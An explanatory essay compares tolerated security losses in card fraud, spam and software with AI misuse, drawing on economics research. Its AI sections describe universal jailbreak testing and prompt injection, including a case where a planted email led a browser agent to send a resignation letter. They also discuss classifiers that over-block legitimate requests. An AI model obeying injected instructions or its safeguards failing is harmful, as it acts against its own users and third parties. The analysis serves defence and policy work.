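# When industries tolerate security failure: card fraud, spam, software flaws and AI misuse

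## What does it mean for an industry to tolerate security losses?

Some security failures cause losses year after year in industries that know a good deal about preventing them. Thieves buy things with stolen card numbers, spammers fill mailboxes, and criminals break into computers through flaws that software companies could have avoided. Security engineers and economists have asked for decades why these losses persist. The same question now applies to AI models, which some people use to help with fraud, cyberattacks or worse.

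Suppose a cardholder in the United States finds a $17 charge from an online shop she has never used. She presses a button in her bank's app and gets her money back. *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a rule published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. She owes nothing if the thief used only the card number, as in an internet order. The bank need not investigate her claim if it does not try to make her pay.

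The bank can now try to recover the $17 from the shop through a chargeback, which reverses the payment. Either the bank or the shop usually bears the loss, as Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan explain in a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. But a small sum is hardly worth pursuing. Mastercard's *2025 state of chargebacks* (2025), which draws on a survey of banks and merchants in four countries, puts the cost of processing one dispute at $9 to $10 and the average amount that banks write off at $17.90. Merchants told the research firm Javelin that each chargeback costs them $46 in outside fees and $82 in internal work, according to Mastercard's *Chargebacks* (2026). At those averages, a shop that contests a $17 charge loses money even when it wins.

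A quick refund also pleases the customer. Two-thirds of the card issuers in Javelin's survey reported that cardholders used the card more after a fraud dispute was resolved in their favor. So the bank refunds the $17, writes it off and does nothing more, and the thief keeps the goods.

Nobody in this story has fixed the weakness that made the theft possible, which is that a card number is a secret the customer must give to every shop. The payments writer Patrick McKenzie treats this reliance on widely shared secrets as the system's founding mistake, and in *Secrets designed to be divulged and other payment oddities* he also describes the sales merchants would lose if they checked buyers more strictly. Some shops text a code to every buyer, telephone first-time customers before shipping, or refuse to sell to anyone without an account. Each of these steps turns away honest buyers along with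 thieves, and most merchants still let shoppers check out as guests, even though this leaves them with less evidence in a dispute. In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, McKenzie calls the fraud "possible by design". Governments, banks and businesses could have chosen a payment system with far less fraud, but it would also have had far less commerce.

### Three tests

A *tolerated-loss regime* is a lasting state in which people expect losses from security failure, budget for them or ignore them, and nobody able to end the losses gains by doing so. The term describes an arrangement without condemning it. Three tests identify one:

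- The losses persist for years.
- Known remedies go unused.
- No party able to apply those remedies gains by doing so.

An industry can meet the test of unused remedies even though it uses some remedies, as every industry does. Online shops, for example, check billing addresses and score orders for risk. The test is whether some further measure would prevent a good part of the remaining loss, and whether the people who could adopt it have not done so. "Gains" means gains after all costs, including sales lost when customers give up at the checkout.

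The arrangement is stable because a firm gains nothing by moving first. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 paper by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Moore, gives an example from the internet. Engineers had designed more secure versions of the protocols that look up addresses and route traffic, but the benefit to each adopter depended on how many others adopted them, so everyone had a reason to wait. Two other security protocols, SSH and IPsec, spread without that difficulty because a firm could use them internally and benefit at once.

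A party may not gain from prevention for either of two reasons, and the tests do not distinguish between them. Prevention may cost more than the total loss to everyone. Or it may be worth the cost overall, but much of the loss falls on people other than the party able to prevent it (the *external share* of the loss). Much of the disagreement over whether to accept such regimes is about which reason applies in a given industry.

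A lasting loss doesn't count as tolerated if nobody knows how to prevent it. This is true of losses from a *zero-day vulnerability*, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, on the day an attacker first uses it, although the careless habits that produced the flaw may have been tolerated. A loss also doesn't count while someone is busy fixing its cause. If a researcher reports a flaw and the software company spends six weeks on a repair, break-ins during those weeks happen because the repair takes time. Since a company can always say it is working on a problem, it helps to look at the record over several years. If the work is real, the losses from that cause should shrink relative to the business that gives rise to them.

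### Card fraud, spam and software flaws

The payment card fraud of most interest here is *card-not-present fraud*, which happens in remote purchases, where no physical card is read. The attackers are thieves who have obtained card numbers and some customers who dispute purchases they really made. Merchants bear much of the loss and banks bear some, while cardholders usually get their money back. Merchants could prevent more of this fraud by making stricter checks, banks by better verifying who is paying, and card networks by changing the rules that both must follow.

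Spammers send unwanted messages in bulk to sell things or defraud people. The losses fall on the people who read and delete the messages, the few who fall for them, and the email providers that pay for filtering. Several parties could help prevent spam. Many spammers send through other people's infected computers, whose owners may notice nothing. Anderson and Moore compare insecure computers on the internet to air pollution, because the people who connect them do not bear the full consequences. Spammers also need ordinary commercial services to get paid. A service that many attackers depend on and few companies supply is a *choke point*, and its suppliers could do much to reduce spam if they had reason to.

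Flaws in software let criminals and governments break into the computers that run it. Users, and the people whose data they hold, suffer most of the damage. The vendor is best placed to prevent it, and Anderson and Moore judged that most commercial software contained flaws its makers could easily have avoided. Buyers rewarded new features and early release, and could not tell a secure product from an insecure one. Some vendors now pay outsiders a reward, called a *bug bounty*, for reporting flaws, but attackers also pay for the same discoveries.

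### The AI case

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company trains such a model on a very large amount of text, then usually runs it on its own computers and lets customers send it requests, known as prompts. Training gives the model knowledge that is useful for both good and bad purposes. The internet security engineer Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the model will try to do what the user asks unless the company takes special measures.

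*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. In refusal training, the company further trains the model to decline certain kinds of request. *Classifiers* are separate programs, often small AI models, that read the user's prompt or the model's answer and block what they classify as forbidden. Companies also monitor use to close the accounts of people who keep asking for harmful things, and they may limit the riskiest capabilities to approved customers. Because each safeguard sometimes fails, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends combining several, so that one may catch what another misses.

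Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built its classifiers from a written set of rules on what the model may and may not discuss. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a question about mustard, which the model answers, and one about mustard gas, which it does not. Other cases are harder to distinguish, and the classifiers may block a nuclear physics student's innocent question. This is a *false positive*, meaning a legitimate payment, message or request that a security measure blocks. AI companies therefore face a choice much like the online shop's. Stricter safeguards stop more attackers but also annoy more customers, and the extra filters use computing power, which costs money.

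A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. Some jailbreaks work on only a single question. A *universal jailbreak* can be reused across a whole class of harmful requests, so it is far more valuable to an attacker, and it is easy to pass on. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI companies' safeguards by trying to break them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, records a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested, although some systems had become much harder to break.

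Progress since then has been uneven. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested a large sample of common jailbreaks on four leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found many for Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They didn't test methods that adapt to a model's responses, so the latter two may still be vulnerable. They judged that the weaker models could have resisted these attacks with defences that other developers had publicly described and were already using, a finding that bears directly on the test of unused remedies. AISI had likewise concluded that the strength of safeguards depends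 mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them.

So a known remedy was going unused, at least that summer. One round of testing cannot show whether this will go on for years, or what the two companies would have gained or lost by catching up.

In *prompt injection*, which people often confuse with jailbreaking, the user is honest and the attacker is a third party. The attacker hides hostile instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for the user, such as an email it has to summarise or a web page it visits. The user is the likely victim, and the danger grows as companies give these systems the power to send messages, change files or spend money. Rescorla reports that nobody knows a robust defence and that there may be none for models built in the current way. If that is right, prompt injection fails the test of unused remedies and is closer to a loss that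 nobody knows how to prevent. However, a company can limit the damage by assuming that an attacker will sometimes succeed and restricting what the system can reach. A company that skips this precaution has left a known remedy unused.

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, with or without a jailbreak. Many attackers don't need one. When Grok's image generator was added to the social network X, it had no effective restriction on explicit pictures, and users had it turn ordinary photographs of people into explicit ones on a large scale. Rescorla observes that tools for detecting nudity already existed, so the provider could probably have prevented most of this. AISI also found that models with safeguards answered some malicious requests directly. A count of jailbreaks therefore leaves out part of the harm, possibly a large part.

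*Open-weight models*, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, run and alter, complicate matters further. A developer's classifiers and monitoring don't cover copies run on other people's computers, and users can cheaply undo the model's refusal training. The developer cannot repair or recall copies already in circulation, so any remedy has to come before release. One possible remedy is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well in open-weight models of proteins, but that further training by a user might restore what the developer had left out. Withholding the model is a known remedy, but it imposes a large loss on everybody who would have used the model honestly.

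### Four positions

The debate over whether to tolerate such losses includes four positions. McKenzie holds that some fraud is worth accepting because eliminating the rest would cost honest people more than it saved them. Anderson and Moore see a failure of incentives, in which the people guarding a system do too little because others suffer when it fails. Those who fear that AI will help someone build a weapon capable of mass killing reply that nobody can budget for a loss of that size, however rare. Rescorla considers it impractical to stop skilled people from misusing models and would focus instead on the harm that follows.

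## The view that some loss should be accepted

McKenzie thinks it would be silly for a company's director of fraud to aim for zero fraud, just as it would be silly for a marketing director to plan on spending nothing. A shop could prevent nearly all fraud by insisting on a handshake with every new customer, since few professional fraud gangs live nearby. But it would also lose sales, because most of its customers live too far away.

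How much fraud to accept depends on the business. A company that sells video games or streaming may have a profit margin above 90%, so a theft costs it little compared with a lost customer. It will tolerate a good deal of fraud to keep its checkout easy. A shop that sells game consoles earns little on each sale and loses an expensive item in each theft, so it may hold every customer's first order until someone has spoken to the buyer. McKenzie thinks this variety is broadly good. He would also accept some cheating on welfare benefits and taxes, though he doubts that many politicians would say so.

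McKenzie's *Fraud levels are a policy choice* argues that merchants, banks and lawmakers set the amount of fraud by choosing how much to check. McKenzie traces the idea to Dan Davies, whose book *Lying for Money* describes fraud as "an equilibrium quantity". He also defends some checks that customers find annoying. Amazon makes customers retype their full card number when they add a new delivery address, which stops a thief who has broken into an account from having goods sent to himself. Customers rarely have to do this, and it saves Amazon a lot of money. Even a merchant who accepts some fraud has good reason to use a check that saves money and rarely bothers customers.

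### A worked example

Suppose a company would lose $100 million a year to fraud if it did nothing. If it spends *z* million dollars a year on prevention, its loss falls to 100/(1 + *z*) million. The first few million prevent a great deal of fraud and later ones prevent less and less. The company wants the lowest total of loss and spending:

Total = 100/(1 + *z*) + *z*

The company should keep spending until one more dollar saves only a dollar of loss. The saving per extra dollar is 100/(1 + *z*)², where *z* is the amount spent, and it equals 1 when *z* = 9. The company then spends 9 and loses 10, for a total cost of 19. Spending another 10 would reduce the loss by only 5.

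Now suppose that every million spent on checks also turns away honest orders worth three million in profit. The total becomes 100/(1 + *z*) + 4*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 4. The company should now accept a fraud loss of 20, twice as much as before.

| Spending | Fraud loss | Loss plus spending | Cost of false positives | Total with false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
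| 4 | 20 | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| 9 | 10 | 19 | 27 | 46 |
| 19 | 5 | 24 | 57 | 81 |

*All figures are in millions of dollars a year.*

The example assumes that each further reduction in fraud costs more than the last. This is often true of extra checks, but not necessarily of a redesign. If the company could end the fraud for $15 million a year without turning anyone away, it should, because that is less than $19 million. The case for accepting loss is therefore strongest where nobody has a cheap way to remove the cause.

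Cooper and Zywicki (2017), in *A Chip Off the Old Block*, a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, make the same argument about payment cards. Stricter security reduces fraud but adds friction, and they favor minimizing the sum of the two. Some of the friction is lost time: they cite a 2016 newspaper report that paying with a chip card took 13 seconds on average, compared with 6 for swiping a card. The rest comes from refusing legitimate payments. A customer with several credit cards can try another, but someone who has only a debit card may have to go home without medicine or baby formula. Statistics on fraud losses leave out both the lost time and the refused payments.

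Email has the same problem. A provider could block nearly all spam by delivering only messages from people in the recipient's address book, but the recipient would then miss messages from new clients.

### The economics of law enforcement

Economists had applied this reasoning to crime in general long before anyone shopped online. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, asks "how many offenses should be permitted". He would choose the number that minimizes the total loss to society:

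*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *bpfO*

Here *O* is the number of offenses and *D* is the harm they do, minus the offenders' gain. *C* is the cost of catching and convicting people, which rises with *O* and with *p*, the share of offenses that end in a conviction. The last term is the cost of punishment, where *f* is the punishment's harm to a convicted offender, measured in dollars, and *b* is the cost to society of each dollar of that harm. For a fine, *b* is about zero because someone else receives the money. For prison, it is more than one because taxpayers also pay for guards and buildings. A government could deter nearly everyone with enough police and harsh enough sentences, but beyond some point these would cost more than the crimes they prevented.

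Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, concludes that a society must stop short of complete enforcement because "enforcement is costly". This conclusion doesn't depend on subtracting the criminal's gain from the harm, since Stigler doubts that society places any value on what a murderer or arsonist gets out of the crime.

Stigler's costs include the harm to innocent people who are charged or convicted, the false positives of a legal system. He also complains that enforcement agencies don't fully account for the costs they impose on others. An agency that undercounts these costs may well enforce the law too strictly.

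### How much should a firm spend?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modeled how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. They used two families of curves to describe how spending reduces the chance of a breach. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing more on security.

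The worked example above belongs to the first family, in a simple version for which the ceiling is 25%. The company should spend 9 against an expected loss of 100, or 9%. There is a ceiling because a firm does best to spend nothing when a dollar of security achieves almost nothing, and needs to spend only a little when a dollar achieves a great deal, since a small sum then removes most of the danger. Spending is largest as a share of the expected loss somewhere between these extremes. In the second family, highly vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm may do best to leave it as it is.

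The 37% figure depends on the assumption that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it regards a certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equally bad. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that the firm counts only its own losses and already has basic security in place, so new spending involves no fixed costs. They excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets, where they thought risk neutrality was unrealistic.

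The figure also depends on the choice of curves. Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling applied more widely, and Willemson proved in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it does not. He constructed curves that meet all their conditions but put the best level of spending close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, it came close to 100%. His curves describe threats that a firm can eliminate, or almost eliminate, if it spends enough. A manager using the 37% rule therefore needs to know what kind of threat the firm faces. The safer conclusion is that a firm of this kind should never spend more on security than it expects to lose without it.

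### What is a user's time worth?

Some costs of prevention fall on users and never appear in any firm's accounts. Herley argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice act rationally, because following it would cost them more than the attacks do.

The best example from Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, is phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to collect passwords. He put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage, 33 cents pays for less than three minutes. Advice that takes longer than that each year costs users more than phishing does, even if it works perfectly. If every user spent a minute a day inspecting web addresses, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, more than 250 times the losses. Banks also refunded most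 victims, so users had even less to gain from the advice.

Herley found much the same with the warnings that browsers display when they cannot verify a website's identity. Nearly all of these warnings were about honest sites whose certificates had expired or contained a mistake. He knew of no evidence that a warning had ever saved anyone from harm.

The phishing figure came from earlier work by Herley and a colleague, and he admitted that data on most attacks were scarce. But even if the true losses were ten times higher, a minute a day of users' time would still cost more than 26 times as much as phishing. The calculation applies only to extra effort by users and doesn't justify banks dropping the precautions that keep losses low. Herley recommended that experts count users' time as a cost before giving advice.

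### Scams and AI agents

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI trained another model to attack the agent by rewarding that model for successful attacks. In one attack, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed the instructions hidden in it and sent the user's boss a resignation letter.

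OpenAI trained the agent to resist prompt injection and released the improved version to users. But it wrote that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", would probably never be fully solved. (Social engineering means tricking people into giving away information or access.) The company aimed instead to make attacks harder and more expensive.

Without a complete fix, OpenAI has to choose how much risk to accept. It could prevent most of the harm by keeping the agent away from email and from any site where the user is logged in. Like McKenzie's handshake, this would make the product much less useful, since many people want an agent to deal with their email.

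Classifiers meant to stop jailbreaks also block some harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it expected its biology classifiers to block many harmless questions and pass them to a less capable model. It accepted that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and it describes the choice as a deliberate safety margin. But Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" with safeguards on the development of advanced AI models. The company decided to make those safeguards visible to users, and warned that false positives might increase while it refined its classifiers.

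The cost formula can justify both a shop's leniency about fraud and Anthropic's strictness in biology, because a larger possible loss makes more prevention worthwhile, even when prevention is annoying. But the numbers in the formula are hard to estimate. A company can count the requests it blocks, but it will seldom learn what a blocked biologist would have done with the answer.

### Whose precautions, and whose losses?

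One objection to OpenAI's comparison is that it shifts a developer's duty onto users. Unlike an ordinary scammer, who deceives a person, an attacker using prompt injection manipulates a product that a company designed and sold. Yet OpenAI ended its post by advising users to keep the agent logged out where possible, review its confirmation requests carefully and give it narrow instructions.

Herley's argument is a good reason not to rely on such advice. Every confirmation takes each user a few seconds, and hardly any users are under attack at that moment. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests will probably approve a harmful one too.

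Cooper and Zywicki offer a better way to divide the work. In their model, merchants and the card network should each spend on precautions until another dollar from either would prevent the same amount of fraud. By the same reasoning, the developer of an AI agent should do most of the work, because it can restrict the agent once for all users, while each user would have to remember the precaution every time.

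OpenAI has since moved some way in this direction. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer limits the refunds he can give because some callers will deceive him. ChatGPT now has a mechanism to detect when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation. The user still has to decide, but only in rare cases. The objection is a good argument against asking users for constant vigilance, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's claim that some attacks will always succeed.

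The other, more serious objection is that the argument for accepting loss works only if whoever chooses the loss also bears it. An online shop bears most of the fraud it lets through, so its choice deserves some trust. McKenzie concedes that in other cases, such as identity theft, companies can "spend other people's risk budgets", and he sees a role for regulation there. Becker avoids the problem by counting everyone's costs, but no company has that as its goal. Cooper and Zywicki assume, as a first approximation, that a card network behaves like a planner acting for society. They reason that fraud makes cards less valuable to consumers, so the network has an incentive to keep the total cost down. This is plausible when losses to customers also hurt the network, but much less so when the losses fall on people who aren't its customers.

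A company will probably do too little to prevent security failures if much of the loss falls on others, but it may be too strict if its false positives mainly harm others, like Stigler's enforcement agencies. An AI developer could make both mistakes, because misuse often harms people who are not its customers, and so does the loss of useful research that its classifiers block. Its tolerance of a given amount of misuse is therefore weak evidence that the amount is right for everyone else.

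## The view that tolerated loss is a market failure

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much computer insecurity as technical weaknesses do. Many engineers have instead treated security as a technical problem that better cryptography, firewalls and testing would solve. Anderson expected problems wherever one party could protect a system and another would suffer if it failed. On this view, a company may tolerate security failures because other people bear most of the losses.

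Such losses can persist for four reasons: they fall on outsiders, buyers cannot judge security, companies race to market, and laws or contracts pass the risk to someone else.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

An *externality* is an effect of one party's decision on people who have no part in it. Anderson takes an example from the economist Hal Varian, about attackers who flooded several well-known websites with traffic from hijacked computers in early 2000. A computer's owner might happily pay $100 for software to protect the machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using that machine against Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson compares this to a hundred peasants who graze sheep on a village common. A peasant who adds a sheep gets almost the full benefit, while the other 99 each suffer a little, and eventually the grass is gone.

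Companies face the same temptation. Some utilities save money by sending control messages over the internet. Moore and Anderson (2011) point out in *Economics and Internet Security* that if an attack then causes a long power cut, the utility loses some revenue but its customers lose far more. The security writer Bruce Schneier similarly notes that when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in 2024, the failure cost the company a fraction of what it cost the global economy.

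The earlier example of the company facing $100 million a year in fraud can show how much this matters. Leave out false positives for now, and suppose that the company bears only a share *s* of the loss. It will minimize its own costs:

Own cost = 100*s*/(1 + *z*) + *z*

By the same reasoning as before, it stops at *z* = 10√*s* − 1.

| Company's share of the loss | Spending | Total loss | Company's own cost | Cost to everyone |
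|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| 25% | 4 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| 4% | 1 | 50 | 3 | 51 |
| 1% | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

*All figures except the shares are in millions of dollars a year.*

Each of these outcomes is stable because the company would lose money by spending more, however much others would benefit. A company that bears a quarter of the loss could prevent another $3.3 million of fraud by raising its spending from $4 million to $5 million, but it would save only $0.8 million itself. A company that bears 4% of the loss could prevent another $16.7 million by raising its spending from $1 million to $2 million, but it would save less than $0.7 million.

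The company will also reject some worthwhile redesigns, such as the earlier one that ended the fraud for $15 million a year. If the company bears a quarter of the loss, fraud and prevention now cost it only $9 million, so it will refuse the redesign even though the total cost to everyone is $24 million.

The 25% row matches the earlier case of a company that bore the whole loss but held back to avoid turning away honest customers. In both cases the company spent 4 and lost 20. An outsider who saw only those figures could not tell whether the company was sparing its customers or neglecting losses that fell on other people, so the same accounts could fit either McKenzie's theory or Anderson's.

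### Buyers who cannot judge security

Anderson uses the "market for lemons", a theory by the economist George Akerlof, to explain why so many products fail the people who buy them, a problem that externalities do not explain. Suppose 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on offer. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

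Software buyers have the same difficulty, and Anderson and Moore add that in many cases even the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is. A vendor that spends an extra year on testing cannot prove the result to buyers, so it cannot charge for the work, and it loses the sale to a rival that spent the year adding features. Better security would help a vendor compete only if buyers had some way to recognize it.

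How well independent testing works as a remedy depends largely on who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the government evaluated products that it would rely on. A later European scheme and the international Common Criteria had vendors pay for the evaluation, so vendors could look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the Common Criteria and found the approach unsatisfactory in every one.

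How far the lemons problem applies to AI depends on who gets hurt. A company that buys an AI agent to handle its email would suffer from a successful prompt injection, so it would pay for better protection if it could tell which products offered it. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop other customers from using the same model for fraud, even if it can measure those safeguards perfectly. Published test results should therefore do more to reduce prompt injection than misuse.

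### The race to market

Many kinds of software become more valuable as more people use them. Customers choose the operating system with the most programs, and programmers write for the one with the most customers. The first copy may cost millions to produce and later copies almost nothing, and switching products is expensive for customers. One firm often ends up dominating such a market, so a vendor gains more by releasing a product early than by making it secure. Anderson considers it perfectly rational for vendors in these markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

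Security can also annoy the outside programmers a new platform needs. Microsoft built access controls into Windows NT, for example, but they often made no difference because most applications ran with an administrator's privileges. Anderson and Moore observe that vendors commonly neglect security while building their market position, then add too much later to lock customers in. A vendor that put security first would risk losing the market before anyone saw the benefit.

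AI companies race to release new models, but a business can often replace one company's model with another's more easily than it could change its operating system. Where switching is easier, being first brings a smaller reward, so this part of the argument is weaker for AI than it was for Windows.

### Passing the risk to someone else

A firm can also use law or contract to shift a loss onto someone else, which economists call *liability dumping*. Anderson's example is digital signature laws. If a bank builds a system that relies on electronic signatures and someone forges one, these laws put the loss on the apparent signer, who had no say in the system's design. A security certificate can make that person's position worse, because a court may be less willing to order the release of technical documents about a certified product.

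Anderson and Moore judge that software vendors have succeeded in dumping most of their risks. Dumping risks can also hurt the firm that does it. British banks could blame customers for disputed cash machine withdrawals, and they suffered more fraud than American banks, which could not.

A dumped liability, unlike the harm done by a hijacked computer, results from a rule that somebody chose, so a court or legislature can reverse it. But the arrangement tends to last because the firm gains a great deal from it, while each customer has only a small sum at stake. Anderson expected businesses and governments to create two new perverse incentives for every one that regulators removed.

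### Two competing providers

Competition may prevent even a well-meaning provider from doing more to stop misuse. Suppose two AI providers each earn $100 million a year before counting any harm. Misuse of each provider's model does $20 million of harm, and the provider bears a quarter of it. Either provider could stop the misuse with a check that costs $2 million a year, but the check irritates honest users. If only one provider adopts it, customers worth $10 million a year move to the rival, along with everyone who was misusing the model.

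| Who adopts the check | Provider A earns | Provider B earns | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95 | 95 | 40 |
| Only A | 88 | 100 | 40 |
| Both | 98 | 98 | 0 |

*All figures are in millions of dollars a year. Earnings are after each provider's share of the harm.*

If A alone adopts the check, it loses $7 million and prevents no harm. If A has already adopted it, B still earns more without it. So neither adopts it, though both would be better off if both did.

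The result would change if the providers bore more of the harm. If each bore more than 30%, neither would gain by dropping a check that both had adopted, but neither would adopt the check first unless it bore more than 60%. The example is deliberately harsh because it assumes that every attacker can switch providers. If the stricter provider's model is much better, some attackers will find the rival's model a poor substitute, and fewer customers will leave.

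Internet service providers faced a similar choice when criminals infected their customers' computers. Moore and Anderson report that most did nothing. The infected computers mainly caused trouble for other people, while a provider that warned its customers or cut them off had to pay staff to answer their calls. Dutch providers signed an agreement to notify and quarantine customers with infected computers, partly because they feared that without one, customers would switch providers instead of cleaning up their machines.

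Even so, a survey found that Dutch providers were contacting or quarantining only about 10% of infected customers. The providers replied that they had notified everyone they knew about, but their lists of infections were very incomplete. A joint agreement can remove providers' fear of losing customers, but it gives them no reason to look harder for infections.

### Who invests in AI safety?

AI companies often sell access to their models to other businesses, which build products on them. The AI company and the business may each leave some of the safety work to the other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. The chatbot saves the agencies money, but it sometimes gives customers bad legal advice, and the agencies bear the cost.

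The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each firm bargains with the provider over a fee, decides how much training to add, and then competes for customers. The firm's cost for each unit it sells, before the fee, is:

*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's data suit the firm's task less well than the firm's own. A higher β means training reduces accidents faster. Training can reduce the part of the cost that depends on *b* but not the part *a*. The formula has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's curves for security breaches.

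Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because its fees recover only part of the benefit that its training gives every firm. Suppose firms pay by subscription and still add some training of their own. If the provider has half the bargaining power and ρ is also one half, it supplies only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference, so the product is just as safe, but making it safe costs more.

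In this model, a minimum standard never lowers total investment in safety, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms. But a very strict one reduces profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The effect of new liability for the provider is less predictable. It gives the provider a reason to prevent accidents but also makes the whole business less profitable, so investment can fall if training does little to reduce the cost. If the law merely moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nothing else changes.

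Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reached a more worrying conclusion about standards. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. In the simplest version, revenue depends only on safety. Suppose each company earns 2 per unit of safety in the finished product, and adding *x* units costs it *x*². Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company makes a profit of 3.

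Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.8 and asks nothing of the developer. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist must reach 1.8 anyway. The developer's profit rises to 3.6. The specialist's falls to 0.36, but the specialist still does better than it would by giving up. The rule makes the product less safe. If the regulator instead requires 2 units from the developer and a final level of 4, each company makes a profit of 4 and the product is twice as safe as it was without regulation. Both gain because each can count on the other's effort.

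Tsoy does not find that weak standards backfire, and attributes Laufer and colleagues' finding that they can to a simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the negotiation probably matters too. Laufer and colleagues have the companies agree how to divide the revenue before the developer invests, so the developer gains nothing by saving the specialist money. In Tsoy's model they negotiate the fee after the investment, so the provider can charge for what it has saved the firms. A regulator would therefore need to know how AI companies write their contracts before relying on either result.

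Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. For misuse, the most important assumption is that the firms using an AI model pay for its accidents. When a criminal uses the model to defraud a stranger, perhaps nobody in the supply chain pays, and then the market incentives Tsoy describes disappear.

### When danger comes to look normal

The explanations so far depend on somebody weighing the costs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organization gradually came to accept a danger before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had warned that cold could affect the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets, and they advised against launching below 53°F. The temperature that morning was 36°F.

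According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan found in the records that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure. She had expected to find calculating managers who had broken the rules. After flights that damaged the O-rings, engineers looked for the cause and made repairs. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*.

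In *System Effects*, Vaughan compares Challenger with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of foam struck its wing. In both cases the warnings were hard to interpret. After a flight with damage, the next might have little or none, which suggested that the repair had worked. Some damage was so unusual that engineers did not expect it to happen again, and some was so common that it seemed to confirm their predictions. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct. But it had a schedule to keep and annual funding to secure, and it did not stop flights to thoroughly study problems that the shuttle seemed to survive. Senior reviewers depended on the project engineers' analyses and so ratified their original judgment.

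Incentives alone may not solve the problem, because an organization that bears much of the loss may still fail to see it coming. NASA lost its astronauts, its spacecraft and much of its reputation, and still repeated the mistake 17 years later.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay on the blog Embrace The Red. He describes companies that let a model's unreliable output trigger important actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so temporary shortcuts become standard practice and people stop checking. He writes that such companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares the worry and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it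 causes serious economic harm.

The comparison with NASA is imperfect. Rehberger notes that vendors sell AI agents while warning that the agents might compromise the user's system. These vendors have recognized the danger and decided to go ahead, which is closer to the calculation Vaughan expected to find at NASA than to what she found. Her account better fits a customer who reads every action an agent proposes in the first week but approves them all unread by the third month.

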